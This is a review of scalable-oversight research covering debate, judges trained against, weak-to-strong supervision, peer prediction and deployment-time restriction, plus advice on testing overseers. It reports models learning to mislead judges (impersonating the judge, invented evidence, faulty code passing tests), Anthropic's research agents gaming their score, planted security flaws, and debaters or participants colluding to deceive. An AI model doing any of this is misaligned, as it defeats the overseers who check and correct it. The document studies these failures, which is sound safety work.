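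They disagree about whether this kind of oversight could work at all, but they agree that the situation is urgent. Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the right time to slow AI development down is now.

Yudkowsky's strongest objection, in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is that schemes that play AIs off against each other work only as long as the AIs can't coordinate. Sufficiently capable systems could reason about each other's code, predict each other's behavior and act as though they were one agent. The judge would then be watching two debaters that didn't intend to expose each other. Coordination would be easier between two copies of one model, which is what most debate experiments use. Yudkowsky also argued that people can't examine the output of a much smarter system and tell whether its consequences will be good. If he is right, an overseer can be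 misled even without collusion, because neither side's arguments have to be true to be convincing.

Irving's case for debate rests on incentives. A pact between the debaters to deceive the judge is unstable because either could win by exposing the other. The judge needs to be right only about the small claim on which the debate ends, and doesn't need to trust either side or understand the whole problem. The theory is meant for the situation that worries Yudkowsky, in which the debaters are far more capable than the judge and one of them is willing to lie.

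The objection about collusion is strongest if the debaters care about something other than winning. The mathematical guarantees assume that training produces players who try to win, but a system with other aims might accept a loss now to help an ally. Proposer-critic debate gives up some of the protection that Irving relies on, because the critic can agree with the proposer and both can win.

The judge's mistakes are a bigger problem for Irving's argument. Random errors on the final small claims would average out, but systematic errors would not. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Voudouris and colleagues, which found that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. A debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to look for such errors. Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries, because different judges make different mistakes. In Carro's experiment,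 voting as a group helped the human judges but had no measurable effect on the model judges.

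## Using a weaker model's signal to train or limit a stronger one

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's verdict did not change the generator. Developers want to use verdicts to train the generator or to decide which of its actions to allow, and accuracy alone is not enough for either purpose.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time, and an overseer accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the overseer accepts 54 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. A developer then trains the generator by reinforcement learning, rewarding each accepted answer so that the generator becomes more likely to give similar answers. Each of the 8 accepted errors gets the same reward as an accepted correct answer. If the generator learns to make all 40 of its errors resemble those 8, the overseer will accept 94 answers out of 100, although the generator is still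 right only 60% of the time. The overseer's true negative rate will have fallen from 80% to zero without any change in the overseer itself. A generator that learned to get everything right might receive less reward, because the overseer rejects a tenth of correct answers.

### When training rewards convincing answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in people. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, with rewards meant to imitate human approval. People given a few minutes per answer approved more of the trained models' work, though it was hardly more accurate, and they accepted wrong answers much more often than before the training. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence,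 and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

Much of this effect may have come from faults in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward answers for how convincing they sounded. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with people, and they still accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

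Three experiments from 2026 used mathematics problems that the generator could read in full, and the effect still appeared. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models trained on their own verdicts on their own answers. The judge passed 72% of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers before training and 94% afterwards, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When the researchers instead rewarded answers that matched the true one, the judge's leniency hardly changed and accuracy rose slightly. Starting with a strict judge didn't help. The strictest of three judges accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 93% afterwards, the highest rate of the three.

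In the experiment closest to real oversight, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to write comments in its answers that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and was doing so about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A weaker version of the judge, without private reasoning and limited to 50 words, failed sooner.

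The researchers could see the peak only because they had the true answers. A developer without those answers would see the reward rising and keep going. Two simple remedies, showing the judge two solutions at once and making the generator number its steps, did worse than the original method. Rewarding a critic for opposing the generator kept the judge reliable for longer, but only when the critic's output was limited in length.

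Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether the capability gap or the judge's own ability determines how badly this goes. Twelve pairings of small models trained on grade-school mathematics. These are some of the results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 rounds of training:

| Judge | Generator's accuracy, before and after | Answers the judge accepts, before and after |
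|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 33%, 9% | 68%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33%, 25% | 57%, 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33%, 33% | 47%, 58% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 33%, 21% | 59%, 94% |

The same training with true answers as the reward left this generator's accuracy at about 32%. The judges therefore account for the declines in accuracy but not for the lack of improvement. A generator with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.4 percentage points with true answers but didn't measurably improve with any judge.

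The accepted errors looked ordinary. In one that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, the generator correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less by the end, while the capability gap had no clear relationship with the outcome. But Wang notes that twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the generator, and the exception solved problems about as well as the generator, so the result is little evidence about how a much weaker overseer would do. Size is again a poor guide, since the two 7-billion-parameter judges in the table differ greatly.

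### Training on a weak model's labels

An overseer can also act as a teacher by answering a fixed set of questions, and the strong model trains on those answers. The strong model then can't use trial and error to find wrong answers that the overseer accepts, but it may learn to copy the overseer's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI in three steps:

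1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes.
2. They trained a strong model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct labels, as an estimate of the best it could do.

The result is usually somewhere between the small model's accuracy and this best case, and the share of the distance covered is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

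PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. If the strong model only imitated the weak one, it would also be right 60% of the time, and its PGR would be 0.

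When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, PGR was typically about 50%. It rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged the strong model to be confident in its own predictions. Burns and colleagues explain that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its original training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to do. If a weak label conflicts with that knowledge, the strong model can generalise correctly instead of copying the mistake.

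*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds, in theory and experiments, that a strong model can overfit to a weak model's labels if it trains on them for too long. It also finds that, for this training to work, the weak model must generalise well and have confidence that matches its accuracy.

The results were much poorer when the strong model had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer. This is discouraging because what people want is the kind of thing an overseer would most need to teach. Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may be easier than the real problem. The strong models were trained on a great deal of human-level work on such tasks, while superhuman knowledge might be harder to bring out. A future model may also predict human judgments very well, including mistaken ones, which would make its supervisors' errors easier to imitate.

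Goel and colleagues found that the weak model can contribute knowledge as well as direction. They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The students improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after correcting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects how much more accurate the teachers were at the start, because they had trained on the tasks and the students had not.

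To separate the student's own knowledge from what it learned from the teacher, Goel and colleagues looked at questions that either the teacher or a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Where only the teacher was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels still answered 71.9% correctly, and those answers must have come from its own knowledge. Where only the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels answered 42.2% correctly. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the teacher, though some of it could be luck, because two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

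The usual ceiling, the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, is too low if the teacher knows things the student wouldn't learn from those labels. On average, teachers were right 79.2% of the time, students trained on their labels 82.5%, and students trained on correct labels 86.3%, so the teachers' labels recovered 46% of the performance gap. A student that got right everything that either the teacher or the student trained on correct labels got right would reach 89.2%, and against that ceiling the recovery was only 33%. Better methods could recover more, but the possible gain may shrink if capable models' mistakes keep becoming more alike.

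### AI agents that look for better methods

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes an attempt to have AI find such methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

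The agents had worked on chat tasks, and their methods transferred only in part:

| | Chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | Not given | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method also brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. This single trial tested one idea with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. Anthropic says the agents tended to exploit features specific to the models and data they worked with.

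Some agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the code to check whether it was correct. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Both would have produced a high PGR without any supervision by the weak model, so a high score alone doesn't prove that weak oversight worked. The agents could also submit each idea to a server that calculated its PGR from correct labels, which wouldn't be available for questions that only the strong model can answer.

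### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

*Peer prediction* needs neither correct labels nor a judge that can recognise a right answer. It comes from research on getting honest answers from a crowd when nobody can check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4, although 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. An observer who can't solve the puzzle can therefore tell who understands it better by comparing how well people predict each other's answers.

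The version for language models works as follows:

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. A small model, called the expert although it may know very little, estimates how likely one participant's answer is.
3. The expert reads a second participant's answer and estimates the likelihood of the first answer again.
4. The second participant earns a score for how much its answer helped.
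5. The process repeats for every pair of participants, and each participant's scores are averaged.

The score in step 4 is

score = log(probability after reading the second answer) − log(probability before)

The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is true. If the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the score is log(4), or about 1.4. If it misleads the expert and lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the score is log(0.5), or about −0.7.

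Under certain assumptions, no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected score. The main assumption is a shared prior: the participants and the expert agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains approximately optimal when these beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. The proof requires more participants and experts when their beliefs differ more.

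In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. To restore its accuracy, they collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM, with 0.135 billion parameters. They then trained the less accurate model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

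This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge, about 50 times the size of SmolLM. But three of the four participants were honest, so a score that just singled out the unusual answer would also have done fairly well.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could identify which participants had been told to deceive. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The trend also appeared with the misleading model that Wen and colleagues had trained.

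The proposed explanation is that a capable expert can work out the answer itself, so what it reads makes little difference to its estimates. A weak expert has to rely on the other answers, so an honest answer helps it a great deal and a deceptive one does more damage. This would also explain why stronger experts did badly in another test, which measured how closely scores followed the correctness of individual answers:

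| Size of the expert or judge | Correlation with peer prediction | Correlation with a judge's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because the test compares a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Peer prediction is an alternative when the judge is too weak, but a developer has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on tasks with known answers.

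### Shared mistakes and collusion

In the theorem, a model is honest if it reports what it believes. If every participant believes that the small circle turns three times, they can all answer honestly, predict each other well and earn high scores for the wrong answer. Peer prediction removes an incentive to lie, but it can't correct mistakes that all the participants share, and such mistakes are common among capable models.

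The scores also tracked accuracy much better in some subjects than in others. Across topics within each subject, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics, which would violate the shared-prior assumption.

A very capable model might also know something that no other participant knows anything about. Reporting it wouldn't help the expert predict anyone else's answer, so the model would get no reward for it. This is a serious gap in a method for supervising superhuman models, because much of their value comes from knowing things that others don't.

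Collusion is a further problem because the theorem covers only the case where one participant lies and the rest are honest. Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four participants were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured honest answers when one participant was deceptive, but favoured deceptive answers when two or more were. A much smaller expert did better. Even when most participants were deceptive, a participant that switched to honesty generally improved its own score, although the honest participants didn't always outscore the deceptive ones.

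These participants all followed the same instruction to deceive, and none had been trained to cooperate with the others. Models that learned to coordinate could be harder to catch. The researchers propose using a large and varied group of participants, possibly including people, so that no model can be sure what the others know or will say. They call this a heuristic in their slides and say they aren't satisfied with it.

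### Limiting actions at deployment

Developers can also leave the strong model as it is and restrict what it does. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts how much weight the overseers' concerns carry. An agent suggests several actions and gives each a value. One of the options is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. Each overseer scores every action, and the method calculates

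penalty = sum over all overseers of |score for the action − score for the fallback|

adjusted value = agent's value − λ × penalty

The system takes the action with the highest adjusted value. The overseers have no influence if λ is zero, and the system always takes the fallback if λ is large enough. The overseers don't have to agree about what is good. The penalty counts differences in both directions, so an action that looks safer than the fallback also loses value.

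After each action, someone records whether it caused harm (1) or not (0), and λ changes:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore offsets 19 harmless ones, so λ has no net change when 5% of actions are harmful.

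For example, an agent might value a thorough software fix at 1 and a minimal fallback at 0.25. The thorough fix has a penalty of 1.5. If λ is 0.4, the thorough fix has an adjusted value of 0.4, so the agent chooses it. If the fix turns out to be harmful, λ rises to 0.685. The next time the agent faces this choice, the thorough fix has an adjusted value of about −0.03, so the agent chooses the fallback.

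Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the harm rate after T actions:

harm rate ≤ α + [(λ* − λ₀) ÷ η + 1] ÷ T

Here λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ* is the value at which the fallback is always chosen. If λ* is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11 ÷ T. The harm rate could then exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points over the first 100 actions, but only about one point over the first 1,000. The limit holds for any sequence of tasks, even one an adversary picks.

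The proof assumes that the fallback never causes harm, that every other action receives some penalty, and that someone observes the harm after each action. Random errors or limited delays in those observations weaken the guarantee only modestly. Harm that nobody ever notices is a bigger problem, because the system would treat the harmful action as a success and become more permissive.

The proof doesn't require good overseers. If they can barely tell a harmful action from the fallback, λ keeps rising after each harmful action until the fallback is chosen instead. Poor overseers therefore make the system less useful and the early period longer, but the long-run limit still holds because it depends on the fallback and the observed harms.

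Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal fix for each problem, with the minimal fix as the fallback. In about half the cases, it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough fix. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each fix after seeing four randomly chosen files from the project.

| | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
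|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rates stayed close to their targets, as the theory predicts, but the overseers added very little. If a developer had ignored them and used the thorough fix on a random 9% of the problems and the minimal fix on the rest, about 5% of the fixes would have contained a planted flaw and about 13.5% of the problems would have been solved. With ten overseers, 14.3% were solved, or roughly two more problems out of 300. The advantage over random choice was similarly small at the other targets.

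The overseers seem to have helped more in a text adventure game where players face ethical choices. The violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, against a target of 15%, and the agent's reward stayed about the same. But the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and separate copies of it identified the violations used to set λ, so the weaker overseers relied on feedback from a model as capable as the one they were restraining.

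The method limits how often harm occurs over a long period, so Overman and Bayati don't recommend relying on it for very rare catastrophes. An agent that behaved well for a long time and then caused one disaster would still be within a 5% limit.

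## How to test an oversight claim across domains and model sizes

The claim that a small model can reliably oversee a large one is too vague to test because it doesn't specify how many errors the small model has to catch, how much stronger the large one may be, or which tasks are included. An experiment can prove the claim wrong only if the experimenters commit to numbers before collecting data.

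The error rate that a developer can tolerate determines how many errors the overseer has to catch. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time, the overseer accepts 90% of its correct answers, and no more than 2% of the accepted answers may be wrong. Out of 1,000 answers, the overseer accepts 810 correct ones, so it can let through only about 16 of the 100 wrong ones. It therefore needs a true negative rate of about 84%. The vague claim can then become three hypotheses that could fail:

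| Hypothesis | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| As generators get stronger, the overseer still catches at least 84% of errors and accepts at least 90% of correct answers | Either rate is clearly below its limit for a stronger generator |
| A source, questions or a critic raises balanced accuracy by at least 5 points | The gain over an overseer with equal compute is clearly below 5 points |
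| The results predict how the overseer does with a new generator | The prediction for a generator left out of the analysis is clearly wrong |

"Clearly" means that the whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the limit. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. The first hypothesis needs a limit on both rates because a judge could catch every error by rejecting everything. A developer who cares only about the accuracy of the accepted answers could lower the 84% limit as the generator improves. For a generator that is right 95% of the time, 65% would be enough.

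### Models, problems and forms of help

A reasonable test uses 12 models, in three sizes from each of four developers. Every model solves every problem several times and judges the other models' answers. The judge is in a smaller size class than the generator in 48 of the pairings, 12 within a family and 36 across families. Size is a poor guide to ability, so the analysis should use solve rates in each domain and treat a judge as an overseer only where its solve rate is lower than the generator's. The test should also include models that can solve the hardest problems, because Zhou and colleagues had none and couldn't see whether judging improves once models reach that level.

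Half of the domains should be ones where a program can check the answers, such as numerical mathematics, programming with hidden tests, and logic puzzles. The other half should be domains such as medicine, law and science, where the answers need expert labels. These labels cost much more, but the test should include them because an overseer isn't very useful if it works only where a program could replace it.

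*FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), provides five datasets for this purpose, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Each question comes with long solutions that experts have either confirmed or marked with specific errors. Models inserted some of the errors, which people then reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

Researchers need the marked errors because a judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason, such as having reached a different wrong answer. The marked errors also help explain failures. If debate becomes less accurate on harder questions, the judge may be getting confused, or the debaters may have started making false arguments. Researchers can't distinguish these causes with only a right-or-wrong label, but if they know where the flaw is, they can check whether a debater's objection identifies it.

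In March 2025, Recchia and colleagues found that models differed enough in their ability as critics for weaker ones to serve as judges of stronger ones, and that experts still beat the best models on some datasets. Newer models may have caught up with the experts since then, and they may have trained on the datasets, which are public.

Each pairing should run with and without each of three aids: a source document, clarifying questions and a critic. This gives eight conditions, which would show, for instance, whether a critic still helps once the overseer has the source. Mathematics and logic problems usually have no source, which leaves four conditions. The overseer should be able to ask its questions one at a time. The generator must not see the answer key, which Opus saw in some runs of the ten-question study. The critic should be free to agree with the generator, as it was in the work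 by Elasky and colleagues.

Testing the 48 pairings in three domains of each kind, with 1,000 answers per combination, requires about 1.9 million verdicts, plus the questions and critiques. This is feasible, since Kenton and colleagues' study of debate used about 5 million model calls.

### Baselines that separate the causes

An overseer with help may improve for reasons other than the help itself. It may think for longer, get a second attempt, or read a source that would have been enough without the generator. Each baseline rules out one of these explanations.

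| Baseline | What a comparison with it shows |
|---|---|
| The overseer alone, with the question and the answer | The total effect of the help |
| The overseer alone, with as much computation as the helped version | Whether extra thinking explains the gain |
| The overseer answers its own questions | Whether the stronger model's replies matter |
| The overseer answers from the source, without a generator | Whether the generator adds anything to the source |
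| The critic's verdict, without the overseer | Whether the overseer adds anything to the critic |
| Accepting every answer | Whether the overseer does better than simple deference |

For example, an overseer might have a balanced accuracy of 62% alone and 70% when it can question the generator. If it reaches 65% with equal compute and 68% by answering its own questions, the generator's replies account for only two of the eight points gained. Without such a baseline, the ten-question study would have greatly overstated the value of Opus's replies.

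### When deference looks like oversight

The last baseline, accepting every answer, is easy to overlook and hard to beat. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and proposed a simpler explanation than successful oversight for the results on the exam questions. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't.

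On those questions, participants who sent the assistant more than one message were less likely to be right. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so this doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. The pattern didn't appear on the questions about stories. Recchia and colleagues suggest deference only as a partial explanation of the exam results.

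A rough calculation shows that people could have reached their score with the assistant by deferring to it whenever they didn't know the answer. Alone, they got 57.2% of the four-option exam questions right, as they would if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had kept those 43% and taken the assistant's answer on the rest, and it had matched its overall accuracy of 65.6% there, they would have scored about 80%. They actually scored 75.4%. The assistant probably did worse on the questions people didn't know, but even a somewhat lower estimate would explain their score without any skill at judging its answers.

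The benefit of this strategy is

gain over the assistant alone = share of questions the person knows × assistant's error rate on those questions

If a person knows 40% of the answers, the gain is 14 points when the assistant gets 35% of those questions wrong, but less than one point when it gets 2% wrong. The gain disappears as models get better at the questions their overseers can answer. The strategy never catches an error on questions the person can't answer, which are the ones where oversight matters most.

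Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most people know little about. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for both options.

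Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by always deferring to it. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, though an exploratory analysis found that they helped when the model was wrong. The chance of a bonus for good questioning strategies had no significant effect.

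Participants caught some of GPT-3.5's errors, which raw accuracy doesn't show. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model was wrong. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they agreed with the model in about 82% of the cases where it was right. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 60%, compared with 50% for someone who always defers to the model. But they lost slightly more correct answers by doubting the model than they gained by correcting it.

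In 20 of the 72 successes, the participants contributed little because GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and access to the internet. Each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research online before answering. Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Given the spread of individual scores, the research questions are unlikely to have a true benefit of more than about two points on the questions tested. This may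 be partly because the research questions were poor, since experts judged only about 40% of them likely to help a layperson find GPT-4's errors.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have counted every confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. Ten other people worked without any AI and scored 73%, about the same as the participants who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 of those participants. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers did harm, but the comparison is a good reason to include a group that never sees the generator's answer.

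These participants were people, so the results apply only indirectly to small models. Deference is easier to detect when the overseer is a model, because experimenters can test beforehand which problems it can solve. If it catches errors on the problems it can solve but almost none on the others, it is relying on what it already knows, and its performance will probably get worse as the capability gap grows. For each result in the grid, experimenters should therefore report the true negative rate separately for problems that the overseer can't solve.

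### Other explanations for a difference

A true negative rate that falls as generators get stronger may have causes other than the capability gap.

| Confound | How it misleads | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Overseers miss errors that they would also make | Compare pairs from the same family and from different families at the same capability gap |
| Answer length | Stronger generators may write longer answers, which may impress judges or tire them | Compare correct and wrong answers of similar length |
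| Difficulty | Stronger generators fail mainly on harder problems | Use problems on which every generator has given both correct and wrong answers |
| Contamination | A judge may remember a published answer | Use problems newer than the models, and test reworded versions |
| Share of correct answers | Accepting everything looks accurate when most answers are right | Sample equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, and report both rates |

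Choosing only problems that every generator sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong excludes the ones that only the strongest can solve. Those problems matter most for oversight, so the experimenters should analyse them separately. Matching answers by length would be better than cutting long answers to a standard length, because the cut could remove the step with the error.

People may also judge differently when half the answers are wrong, because those who notice will become more suspicious than they would be with a generator that is usually right. A model that judges each answer in a fresh conversation has no information about this mix unless the prompt reveals it. Experimenters can later calculate what the two rates imply for any share of correct answers.

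### How many answers the experiment needs

Small samples produce many apparent effects that later disappear. To compare two conditions that use different answers, with expected accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the experiment an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real difference of this size, with a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 answers in each condition. Detecting a difference half as large, between 80% and 77.5%, takes about 4,200 answers in each condition.

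It is cheaper to have the overseer judge the same answers in both conditions. Only the verdicts that change then carry information, and the number of answers is roughly

n = 7.85 × share of answers where one verdict is right and the other wrong ÷ (difference in accuracy)²

If a critic changes 10% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, accuracy rises by five points and 15% of the verdicts change. About 470 answers are enough to detect that gain if each is judged once with the critic and once without.

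The true negative rate needs much more data, because only wrong answers count towards it. A generator that is 90% correct has to write 5,000 answers to yield 500 errors, and even then the margin of error around a rate of 80% is about ±3.5 points. To detect a fall in the rate from 80% to 75% between two generators, the experiment needs about 1,090 errors from each. That means 10,900 answers from a generator that is 90% correct and 54,500 from one that is 98% correct. Testing therefore requires the most answers from the strongest generators, where the result matters most.

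Collecting several answers to each problem helps less than it appears to, because an overseer that misses an error in one answer will often miss the same error in another. The same formula that gave about two effective votes for nine judges applies here. With four answers per problem and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same problem, a thousand answers provide about as much information as 525 independent ones.

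A grid also creates many chances for false positives. If experimenters test each of the 48 pairings separately at the 5% level, they should expect two or three significant results even if no real differences exist. It is better to fit one curve to the whole grid, for example

log-odds of catching an error = a + b × capability gap + adjustments for domain, family and difficulty

The first hypothesis fails if this curve falls clearly below 84% within the range tested. To test the third hypothesis, the experimenters fit the curve without the strongest generator's results and then use it to predict them. They should try the analysis on simulated data first. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where each person answered only four questions, some planned statistical models were too complex for the data and failed to converge.

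### Testing judges of AI agents

Much of what AI agents do has no answer key. A customer-service conversation can be confusing without containing a single false statement. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, create test cases for this kind of judgment by deciding in advance which of two runs should be better:

1. A model writes instructions that make an agent good, acceptable or bad at one thing, such as friendliness.
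2. The agent does the same task twice, following instructions for two different levels.
3. Two small models compare the runs, and the pair survives only if both prefer the run that was meant to be better.
4. The judge under test scores each run separately. It is right if it gives the better run a higher score, and a tie counts as wrong.

The method produced 1,000 pairs for $23.63, covering simulated airline, banking, retail and telecom customers. The other two qualities were clear communication and solving the customer's problem. To check the labels, people compared the runs in 150 pairs. A majority of them agreed with the intended order in 73.3% of the 150 pairs, and in 84.6% of the 104 that remained after step 3. The labels therefore reflect human preference fairly well, but they don't establish what is true.

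Chang and colleagues tested 25 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 36.8% to 85.1%. Larger models generally did better, but ties explain much of the difference. The last column here follows from the other two:

| Judge | Right | Tied | Right when the scores differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.1% | 4.1% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.7% | 4.9% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.0% | 22.8% | 91% |
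| Qwen3-4B | 36.8% | 56.9% | 85% |

Qwen3-4B gave the two runs the same score more than half the time, but when its scores differed, it was right about as often as much stronger judges. Ties probably occur mostly on hard pairs, so the last column overstates the accuracy of judges with many ties. Still, a small judge may look much worse than it is because it uses only a few round scores. An experiment on overseers should therefore report ties separately and try direct comparisons.

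The filter in step 3 is a problem for testing weak overseers because it removed some real differences that a small model had failed to detect, and a test of small overseers needs those cases. Of the pairs that people had compared, the first small model rejected 36, and people had agreed with the intended order in 14 of them. Three of the 25 judges had also helped to make or filter the dataset, so Chang and colleagues flag their results.

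### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

An overseer that catches unintentional errors may still miss deliberate ones, because a deceptive generator can steer attention away from the flaw. But a model told to deceive may do it clumsily, so its errors can be easier to catch than a strong model's unintentional ones. The experiment should include both kinds of error and report the results separately.

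*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how, when developers optimise AI agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, even without any intention to deceive. To test for this, experimenters can train a generator on the overseer's verdicts and then measure the overseer's true negative rate again.

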